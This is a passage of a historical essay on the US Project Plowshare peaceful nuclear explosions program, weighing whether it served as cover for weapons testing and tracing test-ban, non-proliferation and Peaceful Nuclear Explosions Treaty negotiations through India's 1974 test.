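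On 11 May 1960 Teller presented Plowshare's most urgent projects to Eisenhower and members of the cabinet. He described a sea-level canal across Central America as the most ambitious. Before it could be built, he said, Livermore would have to develop safer explosives and engineers would need a large trial, for which he proposed the harbor in Alaska. Both steps required nuclear explosions, so the President could not approve the canal plan without also making an exception to the pause in testing.

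Robert Wilson, an AEC commissioner, wrote to Teller on 23 May that he had heard good reports of the presentation, especially about the canal. Teller was due to appear before a Senate committee three days later, and Wilson urged him to emphasize that Plowshare was "practically stymied at present unless we resume testing, at least for this purpose".

In his letter, Wilson, an AEC commissioner, coached the head of a weapons laboratory to use a civilian project as an argument for resuming nuclear explosions. The letter is hard to read as entirely innocent, because the people involved also wanted weapons tests to resume. But the point he wanted the senators to hear was true. Nobody could develop a nuclear excavation explosive without setting off nuclear explosions, and an engineer with no interest in weapons would have asked for the same exception. The words "at least for this purpose" also suggest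 that Wilson would have accepted a resumption limited to Plowshare, though supporters of a test ban could reasonably fear that it would not stay limited for long.

Plowshare did not prevent a halt to testing, if that was its purpose. The moratorium began less than five months after the AEC announced the program, and neither Teller's visit to the cabinet nor the promise of a canal ended it. The United States resumed testing in September 1961 because the Soviet Union had already done so.

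### What the explosions were for

One argument against Plowshare is about how it was organized and does not depend on anybody's motives. Livermore, a weapons laboratory, designed the explosives, and in the early years the AEC managed the program through its military division. By the mid-1960s the AEC had a separate division for peaceful explosives, but Livermore was still in charge of the technical work.

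The list of explosions also seems at first to support this view. Nordyke counts 57 percent of them as tests to develop devices, and the share in the official list is almost the same. Nordyke classes only three of the field experiments as industrial, all of them attempts to free natural gas. Most of the others tested how to make craters. Another, called Marvel, sent the energy of a 2.2-kiloton explosion down a pipe a meter wide to study how a shock wave travels along a tunnel.

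Nordyke gives the purposes of the device tests:

| Purpose | Device tests |
|---|---|
| A low-fission explosive for excavation | 9 |
| Making elements heavier than any found in nature | 5 |
| Better ways of placing the explosive underground | 1 |
| A narrow explosive for oil and gas wells that produces little tritium | 1 |

None of these device tests looks like a weapons test under another name. A narrow device that leaves little tritium in a gas well is useful to a gas company. Weapons designers may also have learned a good deal from the nine excavation tests, since some designers had spent years working toward clean bombs. The high share of device tests is therefore reasonable evidence that the civilian and weapons programs shared technology, but weak evidence that the civilian program was a cover, because a real civilian program that needed a new kind of explosive would also have had to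 test it.

Much of the documented help went the other way, from the weapons program to Plowshare. Lombard's Physics Today article explained that Plowshare had no direct interest in how earlier devices performed as weapons, but that their design principles were important for developing its special explosives. Weapons tests had also shown Plowshare's planners what an underground explosion did to rock. In its search for heavy elements, Plowshare set off five explosions of its own and added experiments to at least eight weapons tests, which would have produced the neutrons anyway.

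The interest from industry was real too. *Industrial Development*, a government account of the program's early contacts, reports that inquiries and proposals came from most of the major oil companies, many chemical companies and some mining firms. The AEC decided, with the Department of Defense's agreement, to release general figures on the size, yield and cost of nuclear devices so that companies could judge whether the projects would be profitable. Libby's conversation about oil companies suggests that officials had encouraged some of this interest. Even so, inviting outsiders to check the economics would have been an unnecessary risk if the projects were only a pretense.

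### Weapons testing without Plowshare

The main problem with the idea that Plowshare was a cover is that the weapons program did not need one. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground tests legal, and the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified government documents, argues that the treaty helped the nuclear arms race by making such tests routine. The AEC could openly test weapons under the Nevada desert. A cover would have been most useful during the moratorium, but Plowshare set off no nuclear explosions then.

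Plowshare was also small, with about one in forty American nuclear tests by the Natural Resources Defense Council's count. In May 1958 the AEC's base budget for weapons tests was $45 million, about eleven times the $4 million the commissioners had approved for Plowshare the month before. A program of that size could give Livermore some interesting work and better publicity, but it could not by itself have kept a weapons laboratory going.

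The claim that civilian uses helped legitimize the weapons program holds up better against this objection, because an argument can be useful without being necessary. In 1958 officials did not know that underground testing would remain legal. They feared a complete ban, and the promise of civilian uses gave them a reason to oppose it that sounded better than military superiority. They needed that reason less after 1963, yet Plowshare continued for another fourteen years. The evidence of political motives comes mostly from 1956 to 1960, so it explains why Plowshare began better than why it lasted so long.

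The Soviet program fits this view even less well. The weapons ministry ran that program too, and its designers could learn from every new device. But the Soviet government did not have to persuade voters to accept weapons tests, and it carried out many of them alongside the peaceful explosions. More than half of the peaceful explosions were used for seismic sounding or to create storage caverns, and weapons designers did not need to involve a geologist or a gas company to get a test.

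## The view that sincere promoters were left to judge their own program

Several historians think most of Plowshare's promoters sincerely believed in it. They think the program could continue for years without rigorous scrutiny because these promoters also did much of the evaluating. This explanation doesn't assume that Plowshare's benefits were real or that its purpose was secretly military.

Scott Kirsch, a geographer who wrote a history of the plans for nuclear earthmoving, blames "the hubris of a Cold War nuclear weapons laboratory looking to diversify" in the University of North Carolina's 2005 announcement of his book. He also mentions the politics of nuclear testing and some scientists' desire to turn the bomb into something good. Audra Wolfe, a historian of the Cold War, puts more weight on that desire. She told a reporter in Science Friday's *The Next Big Engineering Tool Of The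 1960s* (2017) that the idea could be "really compelling" to people who had spent their lives building nuclear weapons and wanted some meaning in their work. In *Deep Cut* (2020), a history of the sea-level canal, Christine Keiner objects to calling the nuclear canal a fantasy, because the people who studied it took it very seriously.

Kaufman's *Project Plowshare* (2012) focuses on the AEC as an institution. The historian Jacob Darwin Hamblin describes the book as "a tale of atomic bureaucracy" in which the AEC "tried against all odds to keep the program alive".

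Barletta (2001), in *Pernicious Ideas in World Politics*, is less generous about motives and argues that the weapons laboratories promoted peaceful explosions to prevent a test ban. But he attributes their success to their claim to special knowledge. Some State Department officials and National Security Council advisers feared that other countries would use peaceful explosions as a pretext for building bombs. They lost many arguments to scientists who seemed to be the only people able to judge the technology, an advantage that did not depend on the scientists' sincerity.

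### The AEC's two jobs

According to Pell, the AEC tried to place the technical risks and financial liabilities on private companies while keeping responsibility for radiation safety. The agency that wanted the explosions therefore also decided whether they were safe enough.

TIME's *Nuclear Energy Instant Canals* quotes the AEC's confident verdict on digging: "Large excavations free of serious radioactive contamination can be dug by nuclear explosives." Distillations' *We're Going to Work Miracles* (2024) reports that when Alaskans objected to Project Chariot, the proposed harbor at Cape Thompson, AEC officials wrote that it might be right to accept "some additional risk to the health and safety of the public". Every safety regulator has to accept some risk, but the officials who decided how much the public should bear were also responsible for making the project happen, so they had a strong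 incentive to estimate its benefits generously.

The AEC also interpreted the Limited Test Ban Treaty for itself. It read the ban on debris crossing a border as covering only debris above internationally accepted radiation standards, which would allow much more nuclear excavation for canals.

Secrecy made outside criticism harder. The AEC classified the whole program as secret in 1957 because peaceful explosives and weapons had such similar designs. Skartvedt's master's paper *The Plowshare Program* (1992) argues that the program would probably never have gone beyond planning if the public had been more involved and had known the dangers. That seems too strong. The U.S. Department of Energy points out that most information about Plowshare was public by the time testing began, and 495 people attended an open symposium on it in 1959. The important exception, which had worried Gerald Johnson,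 was the exact radioactivity from the new explosives.

Other parts of the government could still overrule the AEC. In early 1964 the AEC pressed the White House for permission to fire Sulky, a 92-ton excavation test with less than a thousandth of Sedan's yield. According to Keiner, officials feared that Canada or Mexico might detect the debris, and the Johnson administration postponed the test until the following winter. The AEC also sometimes ruled against its partners, as when it refused to let the Austral Oil Company sell the gas from Rulison, the 1969 experiment in Colorado. When opponents of Rulison went to court, a federal judge examined the plan to burn off the gas and found that the AEC was acting with due regard for health and safety.

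The double role made the AEC's safety decisions harder to trust, though it does not show that they were wrong. It also seems to have made officials slow to notice when the standard had changed. In January 1970, weeks after Congress passed a law requiring federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects, the AEC commissioner Theos Thompson told a conference on nuclear explosives that the agency had been doing this since it was founded. One of his two examples was a set of congressional hearings on the effects of nuclear war. The following year, as Keiner recounts, a court decision about a power plant in Maryland forced the AEC to suspend reactor construction for seventeen months while it prepared the required studies. Congress later abolished the AEC, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had no promotional role, took over nuclear safety.

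### From canals to new elements to gas

A common criticism of Plowshare is that its promoters changed its purpose whenever a use failed, from canals to new elements and then to natural gas. The Department of Energy's list gives a purpose for every test, which makes it possible to check. These figures include the tests that only developed devices:

| Years | Excavation | Heavy elements | Natural gas | Other |
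|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–63 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1964–66 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1967–70 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1971–73 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The classification of Miniata, a 1971 device test, is uncertain. The department's chronology describes it as work on an excavation explosive, but it matches the gas-well device in Nordyke's account, so it appears under gas.

The purposes overlapped more than the criticism suggests. The first test for heavy elements came less than five months after Sedan, when hopes for the canal were highest. Distillations dates the shift to gas to 1967, after excavation had shown little promise. But five more excavation tests followed the first gas experiment, Gasbuggy, which took place in December 1967, and excavation testing continued until May 1970.

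The search for new elements ended in disappointment. Two early device tests were meant to prepare for Coach, an explosion planned for the Gnome site in New Mexico to make unusually heavy isotopes. Technical problems and environmental concerns delayed Coach for years before the AEC canceled it.

Promoters pursued several purposes at once, so they did not need to invent a new one each time an old one failed. This is a sensible way to run research, but it also protected the program. A bad result counted against a particular use, such as digging canals or making new elements, but hardly ever against the idea that nuclear explosions would be useful for something.

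### How disappointing results led to more tests

The gas experiments show how a poor result could justify another attempt. Before Gasbuggy, a Livermore representative correctly predicted at a public meeting that the gas would contain too much tritium for unrestricted use unless the company diluted it with clean gas. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Gasbuggy, a plowshare program* still calls the results encouraging, because production rose to six to eight times the previous rate, and cites them as the basis for two more experiments. Rulison's gas had similar problems, and Rio Blanco followed in 1973.

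Somebody outside the AEC had to judge the canal proposal. In 1964 Congress provided for a commission to study a sea-level route across Central America, including whether nuclear explosives could dig it. Congress expected an answer within three years but extended the deadline twice. The five commissioners were at first inclined to favor nuclear excavation. Then geologists found unstable clay shales along the preferred nuclear route in Panama, where the sides of a deep cut might slide into the canal.

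Keiner follows the argument through the commission's meetings. In 1969 its executive director wrote in a draft report that nuclear excavation needed much more research. John Kelly, who ran the AEC's division for peaceful explosives, was appalled by the draft's "degree of negativism". Commissioner Hill, an expert on water resources, had just returned from discussing the shales at Livermore, and he complained that much of what he had heard there was "wishful thinking and not cold blooded technical analysis".

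Kelly tried again in March 1970. Soviet scientists had told him that an explosion squeezes water out of clay, which makes the slopes more stable than ones cut by machines, and he found this reasonable. Hill replied that no nuclear crater was old enough to show whether its slopes would last. Four months later, Hill rebuked his colleagues for having "played along with" Kelly's optimism for far too long. The final report, in December 1970, advised the government not to base any current decision about the canal on nuclear excavation.

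This episode is the best evidence for the historians' view. Kelly seems sincere. He looked for answers to a technical objection, then accepted a favorable one rather easily. Hill heard the same explanation and asked for evidence that did not yet exist.

The commission was hardly neutral. Its chairman, Robert Anderson, was also negotiating a new canal treaty with Panama, and the commissioners avoided telling the Panamanians about the clay shales. But they were free to recommend a canal dug by ordinary methods, while Kelly's division existed only to develop nuclear explosives. Even so, the commissioners wrote in their report that they were confident nuclear explosions would someday be used in huge earthmoving projects, and they recommended developing the technology further.

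### The companies and the people nearby

According to Pell, private partners in the gas experiments agreed to cover 90 percent of Rulison's expected $6.5 million cost and 85 percent of the $8.9 million for Rio Blanco, without knowing whether they could ever sell the gas. This helped the AEC continue experiments that its own budget might not have supported. It also gave the companies a strong reason to ask whether the explosions would be profitable, and some decided not to take part.

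The people who lived near the proposed sites had less say. Planners looked for remote places and tended to describe them as empty. Pell quotes descriptions of the Chariot site as "a barren wasteland" far from any human habitation, although an Inupiat community lived 48 kilometers away. The AEC called the site for Project Ketch, a gas storage cavern in Pennsylvania, a "hole in the map", although it was also about 48 kilometers from the university town of State College and closer to two smaller towns.

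These descriptions made it easier to leave out the harm to residents. They also led planners to overlook people who knew whether a project made sense. The Alaskans pointed out that the harbor would be frozen nine months of the year and that the coal it was supposed to serve could be reached only by dog team, which an engineer could have learned before designing anything.

### Projects that stayed on paper

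Most of Plowshare's proposed projects never led to a nuclear explosion. *The Off-Site Plowshare and Vela Uniform Programs* (Beck, Edwards and King, 2011) describes 36 proposed nuclear projects that involved little more than desk studies, site visits or data from existing wells and mines. The ideas included leaching gold, disposing of sewage from Lake Tahoe and removing hazards to ships. Kirsch found laboratory records of 54 potential excavation projects in 25 countries.

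The Department of Energy and Beck and colleagues give the outcomes of some of the better-developed proposals:

| Project | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Carryall, California, 1963 | Cut a pass for a highway and railroad | The AEC never carried it out |
| Sloop, Arizona, 1965–68 | Break up copper ore for leaching | Kennecott Copper reconsidered because of the copper price and a lack of funds |
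| Bronco, Colorado, 1966–68 | Break up oil shale | Oil companies declined a contract after negotiating it |
| Dragon Trail, Colorado, 1966–69 | Free natural gas | Continental Oil withdrew because it would have to drill deeper than planned |
| Aquarius, Arizona, 1966–70 | Store water behind a dam | The nuclear method cost more than an ordinary dam |
| Cape Keraudren, Australia, 1969 | Dig a harbor | The two governments found too little economic reason to continue |

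Carryall would have used 22 nuclear explosives to make a road cut through the Bristol Mountains, according to KQED's *The Nuclear Canal*. The Santa Fe railroad and the California highway authorities joined the study, and for a time Carryall seemed likely to be the first demonstration of nuclear excavation.

A smaller railroad plan shows how the search for a demonstration could shape a study. In October 1962 a group from Livermore, the Army's engineers, the Southern Pacific railroad and the Bechtel construction company reported on a dozen places where nuclear explosives might improve the railroad's route. It judged none of them economically feasible. The next month the group met to reconsider one of the twelve, near Boca in California, and now estimated that the return would justify the investment. The plan was to blast a cut up to 440 feet deep to shorten the line by about three miles. Beck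 and colleagues note that Livermore was interested in finding a suitable demonstration of large-scale excavation. The new estimate may have been sound, but the group had a reason to keep looking until it found a viable site.

Aquarius received a fairer test. In 1968 Arizona's governor asked for a study of nuclear explosives in water management, including a cost comparison with conventional methods. Federal engineers had already designed an ordinary dam for one of the sites, so the nuclear plan could be compared with an actual design. The best nuclear option, blasting rock loose and building the dam from it, would cost $9.4 million. An ordinary rockfill dam would cost $7.7 million and a concrete one about $9 million. Some of the staff noted that the gap would shrink for a larger dam. In January 1970 Livermore suggested more nuclear experiments to settle the remaining questions, but by March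 the AEC was telling Congress it had no project in mind.

The long list of abandoned projects can therefore support opposite conclusions. Promoters moved from one possible use to another, as Kirsch and Kaufman would expect, but bad ideas often failed at the planning stage, when they had cost little. Checks on individual projects worked best when a company had to pay or when engineers could compare the plan with a conventional alternative. Nobody regularly checked Plowshare as a whole in the same way.

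### Momentum and expectations

Two ideas from the study of technology help explain why such programs continue. The first is technological momentum, a term the historian Thomas Hughes introduced in a 1969 study of the German chemical industry. German chemists had learned to make ammonia under high pressure, and during the First World War the industry built large plants to do it. After the war it looked for other uses for the same skills and equipment, first making methanol and later gasoline from coal. Hughes argued that the people, machines and organizations built around a technology tend to keep it going in familiar directions.

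Plowshare had some of this momentum. In 1961 the AEC gave it its own division, and in 1962 the Army Corps of Engineers set up a Nuclear Cratering Group at Livermore. CER Geonuclear, a private company, took part in a series of gas and oil shale proposals. People in these organizations had reason to look for the next project even if they doubted the last one. But most of Livermore's specialists and equipment could go back to weapons work, so momentum explains less about Plowshare than it would about an industry that had to close its factories if its program ended.

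The sociology of expectations, which Harro van Lente, Nik Brown and others developed from the 1990s, is the study of how promises about a technology attract money and allies before it works. Once other people start to plan around the promise, researchers come under pressure to fulfill it, and a setback becomes a reason to give them more time.

This helps explain why people with no stake in Livermore supported the nuclear canal. Keiner describes how, after deadly riots in January 1964 over American control of the Canal Zone, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers hoped to pressure Panama in negotiations by threatening to build a new canal in another country. They also expected a canal without locks to need some 600 workers instead of 14,000, which would weaken the case for keeping an American colony in Panama. The canal could serve these purposes without being built, or even being possible, as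 long as Panama took it seriously.

### What would have counted as failure

Neither idea shows that a program is a mistake. The German chemists who went from ammonia to methanol had plenty of momentum, and their process worked. Ordinary research programs change their aims too, and competent researchers often try again after a bad result. Plowshare's scientists did learn from their bad results. They revised their estimates of crater size, greatly reduced the fission products from excavation explosives, and designed a gas-well device that produced less tritium. A defender could reasonably say that the historians are describing normal research and calling it stubbornness because it failed.

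One way to tell the difference is to ask whether anyone said beforehand what would count as failure. A stopping rule does this by stating which result, cost or date will end the work. Large medical trials often have such rules and an independent committee that reviews the results along the way, because the people running a trial may be tempted to continue until the numbers improve.

By contrast, most of the purposes in the Department of Energy's list of Plowshare tests were to study an effect, improve a device or investigate feasibility. A test meant "to explore cratering mechanics in hard, dry rock" succeeds as long as the instruments work, even if nobody could ever dig a canal that way. A stopping rule would have been easy to write for gas. Livermore knew about the tritium problem before Gasbuggy, so the sponsors could have set limits on the gas's tritium content and cost, and agreed to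 stop if three wells exceeded either limit.

A rule like that can prevent improvements. If the AEC had promised to stop after one contaminated well, it would never have developed the cleaner device. This is a reason to allow a fixed number of attempts, and to let somebody other than the promoters decide whether to allow more. Congress could have made that decision, since it voted on the AEC's funding every year. A lack of funding did severely restrict the program, according to the publisher's summary of Kaufman's book. But a smaller budget slows work without settling whether it is worth doing.

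Plowshare has no clear end date. Its last explosion was in May 1973, and the program ended in either 1975 or 1977. An official quoted in the same summary called it "dead as a doornail" by the mid-1970s. Estimates of its total cost run to $700 million or more, but they don't show how much was spent in the final years. If little was, the delay reflects how slowly governments close programs more than anyone's faith in nuclear explosives.

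## Could a peaceful explosion be told apart from a weapons test?

Much of the argument over Plowshare's motives would have been easy to settle if outsiders could have told a peaceful explosion from a weapons test. Diplomats tried to distinguish the two for about thirty years, but they kept running into the same physical problem.

A nuclear explosive produces much the same seismic waves under a gas field as under a weapons range. Distant seismometers can help estimate how much energy an explosion released, but not determine its purpose. Weapons designers can also learn from a peaceful explosion. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, John McCone, who had succeeded Lewis Strauss as chairman of the AEC, told senior officials on 9 June 1960 that really useful weapons information required a sophisticated array of instruments. But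 he said any explosion would give at least a "go-no go" result, meaning that designers would find out whether the device worked. They could usually learn more by drilling into the melted rock afterwards and analyzing the isotopes in it.

A government that wants to reassure others therefore has only a few options. It can state its purpose and ask them to believe it. It can let them inspect the device, to show that the design is old and that the government would learn little from exploding it. Or it can accept a limit on yield, so that its peaceful explosions cannot help it develop weapons larger than those it may already test. Governments considered all three options between 1958 and 1990.

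### Plowshare at the Geneva talks

In August 1958, before the test ban talks began, Eisenhower offered to suspend weapons tests and said that any agreement should also deal with peaceful detonations, "as distinct from weapons tests". His negotiators then had to find a distinction that the Soviet Union would accept.

The talks opened in Geneva that October. In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, Burr and Montford (2003) attribute most of the difficulty to verification. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, while the Soviets insisted on what amounted to a veto over the visits. Plowshare added a separate problem, because the United States was asking to set off nuclear explosions under a treaty meant to stop them.

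Craters were especially hard to fit within proposed limits on testing. Harold Brown at Livermore pointed out in a message to General Starbird that the most obvious peaceful explosions were for cratering, according to notes on AEC correspondence put online by ICAAD, a human rights group. One proposal would have allowed testing only underground, which implied that the explosions had to be contained and so ruled out craters.

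By 1960 the same dispute had arisen over Vela, an American research program on detecting underground tests, which also needed some nuclear explosions. On 2 and 3 June the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, rejected the American safeguards and demanded that the Soviets be allowed to fully examine the inside of every device. At the meeting where McCone spoke, Secretary of State Christian Herter said these objections were much like those the Soviets had made to Plowshare.

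The obvious answer was to open the devices, but American law prevented the AEC from showing a device to the Soviets without declassifying it. Declassification might then give the design to countries that had no bomb, when one purpose of the treaty was to stop the spread of such knowledge. The officials considered several ways around this for Vela:

| Proposal | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Declassify old American gun-type devices | Engineers would have to alter them to get the right yields, and could not make one smaller than a kiloton |
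| Ask Congress to let only the British and Soviets see the planned device | It would cause serious trouble with other allies, particularly France |
| Use British devices that inspectors had opened in Britain | Crews would have to take them apart and put them back together, and Britain might not have the right yields |
| Use Soviet devices | The AEC could hardly meet its legal duty to ensure their safety |

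A gun-type device fires one piece of uranium into another, as the Hiroshima bomb did. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, favored this design because it was so old that hardly anyone could suspect the United States of using it to develop new weapons. McCone agreed to consider it. He doubted that the design would help a country without large supplies of nuclear material, because it used so much uranium.

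This could have worked for part of Plowshare. According to the record of the meeting, devices open to inspection might be possible for Gnome and for a plan to extract oil from the Athabasca tar sands in Canada, but not for harbors and canals, which required very advanced technology. Harbors and canals were the projects that Plowshare's promoters cared about most.

### The science advisers' warning

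Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee then presented the problem to the President. The text of the presentation, attached to *Letter From Herter to McCone*, shows that the advisers feared the talks would fail in a way that led much of the world to blame the United States. They thought Plowshare was a less immediate problem than Vela but a harder one.

Their reasoning started from the economics. Engineers could do some exploratory work with chemical explosives and obsolete nuclear devices, but profitable use would depend on "the most advanced thermonuclear weapon design". The United States could not let Soviet inspectors examine those designs in the foreseeable future. It also could not demand an unrestricted exemption for peaceful explosions, because this would create an "almost unlimited means of evading" a ban on weapons development.

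The advisers also doubted that Plowshare was worth the diplomatic risk. They accepted the basic physics, but noted that ordinary methods could achieve most of the program's aims and that nobody had realistically compared the costs. They saw no economic or scientific reason to hurry. They worried that promoters would oversell the program, as others had oversold fusion reactors and nuclear-powered aircraft, and they wanted "an unbiased competent group" to review it before the government pushed ahead. This was in 1960, when Plowshare had not yet set off any explosions, so the lack of an independent judge was already a complaint at the time.

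They also expected widespread doubt about American motives, and reminded Eisenhower of Vyshinsky's speech in 1949.

One of their comments on Vela shows why checking the stated purpose would not have been enough. The planned site for the first explosion had tunnels close to the shot point, with "extensive and obvious" preparations for testing the effects of nuclear weapons on military equipment. These military experiments accompanied a real seismic one, so an inspector could have confirmed that the explosion served seismic research without addressing the Soviet objection.

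The advisers reluctantly concluded that an effective test ban would restrict Plowshare unless the United States could run the program openly. Some of their colleagues disagreed about what the existing moratorium on testing covered. A paper for the June meeting had suggested announcing one or more Plowshare explosions, arguing that they were unrelated to the moratorium. That argument rested entirely on the program's name, and the advisers expected other governments to distrust this kind of exemption.

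Nobody found out whether Plowshare alone could have wrecked the talks. The two sides were already stuck on inspection, and according to Burr and Montford, hopes for an agreement at the Paris summit in May 1960 vanished after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The Western powers tried again in 1962. According to Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), their draft treaty permitted peaceful explosions under rules in an annex, although it was uncertain how much the United States would insist on disclosing. The Soviets would not accept this, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 treated peaceful explosions and weapons tests alike. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* (1963) quotes a report in which George Ball, the acting secretary of state, told President Kennedy that the reason was the difficulty of telling them apart "without additional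 controls".

### Explosions as a service

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 avoided the need to judge a nuclear device's purpose by basing its rules on who owned the device. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to make or acquire them "or other nuclear explosive devices", so calling a device peaceful gave them no exemption. According to an American explanation of the draft treaty, which the National Security Archive has published, the ban covered peaceful devices because their technology was "essentially indistinguishable" from that of nuclear weapons and a country could easily adapt them for use as weapons.

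This seemed unfair to countries that might want a canal. If nuclear explosives were as cheap and useful as the AEC claimed, the treaty would reserve a valuable industrial tool for the five states that already had the bomb. The United States therefore offered to carry out explosions for others. The promise first appeared in the draft's preamble, and negotiators later made it a separate article.

Under Article V, the countries with nuclear weapons would make the benefits of peaceful explosions available to the treaty's other members without discrimination. International observers would be present. The price of the explosive would be as low as possible and would exclude research and development costs. The receiving country would get a harbor or a gas well, but its engineers would never handle the device.

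This was a sensible solution to part of the problem. A customer that never held the explosive could not turn it into a bomb and would learn little about its design. But the article did not stop the supplier from learning from the explosion. It also committed the treaty's members to the idea that peaceful nuclear explosions had potential benefits, before anyone had shown that they were worth having. No country ever received such an explosion under Article V.

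### India's test

India refused to join the treaty, so Article V did not bind it. On 18 May 1974 it set off a nuclear device 107 meters beneath the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan, and called the blast a peaceful nuclear explosion.

The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. Indian engineers extracted the plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel at their own plant. Like the Nagasaki bomb, the device used ordinary explosives to squeeze the plutonium until it was dense enough for a nuclear explosion. Raja Ramanna, a physicist who directed India's main atomic research center, led the small team that built the device in secret.

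The depth of India's explosion does not show what it was for. India gave the yield as 12 kilotons, which many outside analysts think is too high. If that figure is right, the scaled depth was about 52, close to Sedan's 49. An engineer studying craters might have chosen a similar depth, but a weapons designer could have learned from the same explosion whether the device worked.

Openness would have been some evidence of a peaceful purpose. The United States had invited foreign observers to Gnome, whereas India gave no warning of its test. Abraham and Ramana, who have written about Canada's role in the test, say it epitomized the secrecy endemic to India's nuclear establishment. But secrecy does not prove a military purpose, since a government that expected its suppliers to object would also have had reason to hide a peaceful experiment.

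The Canadians did object, and Canada soon suspended its nuclear cooperation with India. Abraham and Ramana quote the view that such a device would break India's guarantee of peaceful use "whatever the device was intended for". On this view, nobody needed to work out what India intended.

India's defense had some basis, though. The United States had spent more than fifteen years promoting peaceful explosions, the Soviet Union was still carrying them out, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty had an article about their benefits. India could reasonably ask why the same explanation was acceptable from Washington and Moscow but not from New Delhi.

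### How other governments answered

Other governments mostly responded by making the materials harder to get. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear policy at a philanthropic organization, describes this response in Asterisk. In 1974 exporting countries produced a "trigger list" of items they would sell only if international inspectors could monitor their use. Suppliers also began meeting as the London Club, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and set voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports. Its published guidelines required buyers to promise not to use the goods to make any nuclear explosive device, with no exception for peaceful ones.

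This approach was easier to enforce than a rule about motives. Inspectors can count fuel rods and measure plutonium before anybody builds a device, and an exporter can refuse a sale without proving that the buyer is lying about its purpose.

Robichaud thinks the test spurred international action, and he reports that membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty grew from 46 countries to 91 by its second conference in 1975. The Central Intelligence Agency had predicted that ten more countries had the potential and incentive to build nuclear weapons, but after 1974 only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea acquired them. Besides export controls, Robichaud credits security guarantees from the superpowers, sanctions and military threats, and he gives perhaps the most weight to a growing belief that countries should not have the bomb.

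### What Ramanna said later

For years Ramanna presented India's atomic program as civilian in origin. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Raja Ramanna* (1987), he traced it to a letter, written before Hiroshima, in which the physicist Homi Bhabha promised that India would be ready when atomic energy became economic. Ramanna's account was true of the program's beginnings, but it didn't establish what the program had built by 1974.

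Ramanna was blunter in October 1997, when he told the Press Trust of India, a news agency, that the Pokhran test had been a bomb and had not been all that peaceful. He compared the device to a gun, which is still a gun whether someone fires it at a person or at the ground.

He had led the work, so this is strong evidence about the device. It is weaker evidence about why the government set it off, because a working bomb could also have been meant to break rock, and India did not test again for 24 years. But by comparing the device to a gun, he conceded the point that other governments had made from the beginning. After India tested again in May 1998, a commentator told the Indian news site Rediff that in 1974 "we said it was for peaceful purposes", but that nobody had used the word so far this time. The commentator added that the new explosions were different in nature and seemed meant to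 check weapon designs against their expected yields.

### The 150-kiloton limit

Less than seven weeks after India's test, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. It did not cover peaceful explosions, so without a second agreement, either country could have tested a one-megaton warhead away from its weapons test sites and claimed the explosion was for canal research.

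The two governments began negotiating that agreement in Moscow in October 1974 and needed six rounds of talks over 18 months. The Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976), a collection of official documents, states that the main American aim was to ensure that peaceful explosions would not provide military benefits that the threshold treaty ruled out. President Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev signed the result, the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, in May 1976.

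The treaty's basic rule limited each peaceful explosion to 150 kilotons, the same limit as for weapons tests, so a country could not test a larger weapon by calling the test peaceful. The negotiators had looked hard for a safe way to allow larger peaceful explosions. The State Department's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* explains that they found none because nobody could distinguish the device technology for peaceful uses from the technology for weapons.

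The two treaties also sorted explosions by place. Any explosion at a declared weapons test site counted as a weapons test, and any explosion elsewhere had to follow the rules for peaceful explosions. An agreed statement added that development tests of nuclear explosives were not a "peaceful application", so they had to take place at the weapons test sites. A country also could not attach weapons-test facilities or instruments to a peaceful explosion, which was the problem the science advisers had noticed in the plans for Vela.

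Under these definitions, only four Plowshare explosions, Gnome and the three gas experiments, would have counted as peaceful. Nordyke's 16 American device tests would all have counted as weapons tests. Sedan and the other crater experiments would have too, because they took place at the Nevada Test Site.

### Groups of explosions and foreign observers

Canals complicated the limit because digging one required setting off rows of explosives almost together. The treaty defined a group as explosions no more than five seconds apart, with each placed within 40 kilometers of another in the group. A distant seismometer would record only their combined energy, so ten explosions of 100 kilotons each would look much like nine of 50 kilotons and one of 550. The 550-kiloton explosion could be a test of a large warhead.

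The treaty dealt with this by increasing the checks as the total yield rose:

| Total planned yield | Check by the other country |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 kilotons | Data before and after the explosion, but no observers |
| 100 to 150 kilotons | Observers if both governments agreed that they were needed |
| 150 to 500 kilotons, groups only | Observers could measure the yield of each explosion |
| 500 to 1,500 kilotons, groups only | Observers could also set up seismometers around the site |

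The treaty banned any group of explosions with a combined yield above 1,500 kilotons. The local seismometers were meant to detect an undeclared explosion that the host might try to hide among the declared ones.

Observers could measure each explosion's yield by lowering an electrical cable into the hole that held the explosive. The shock wave would short-circuit the cable as it traveled outward, and instruments would track how fast the short circuit moved. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave at a given distance, so observers could calculate the yield from the wave's speed. They needed no information about the inside of the device.

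The observers could also examine rock samples, watch crews put the explosive in place, and check that buildings and equipment fitted the stated purpose. They could not open the explosive. They supplied instant cameras, but the host country's staff took the pictures at the observers' request, and each side kept a copy.

Other rules applied to peaceful explosions of every size. The host had to report the purpose, location and planned yield in advance, normally at least 90 days before placing the explosive. In an emergency, such as a runaway gas well, 30 days' notice was enough if the yield was no more than 100 kilotons. The rules also set a minimum scaled depth of 30, calculated with the same formula Nordyke used for craters. For 150 kilotons, that is about 131 meters. Sedan and Chagan were both deeper than the minimum for their yields, so the rule would still have allowed excavation.

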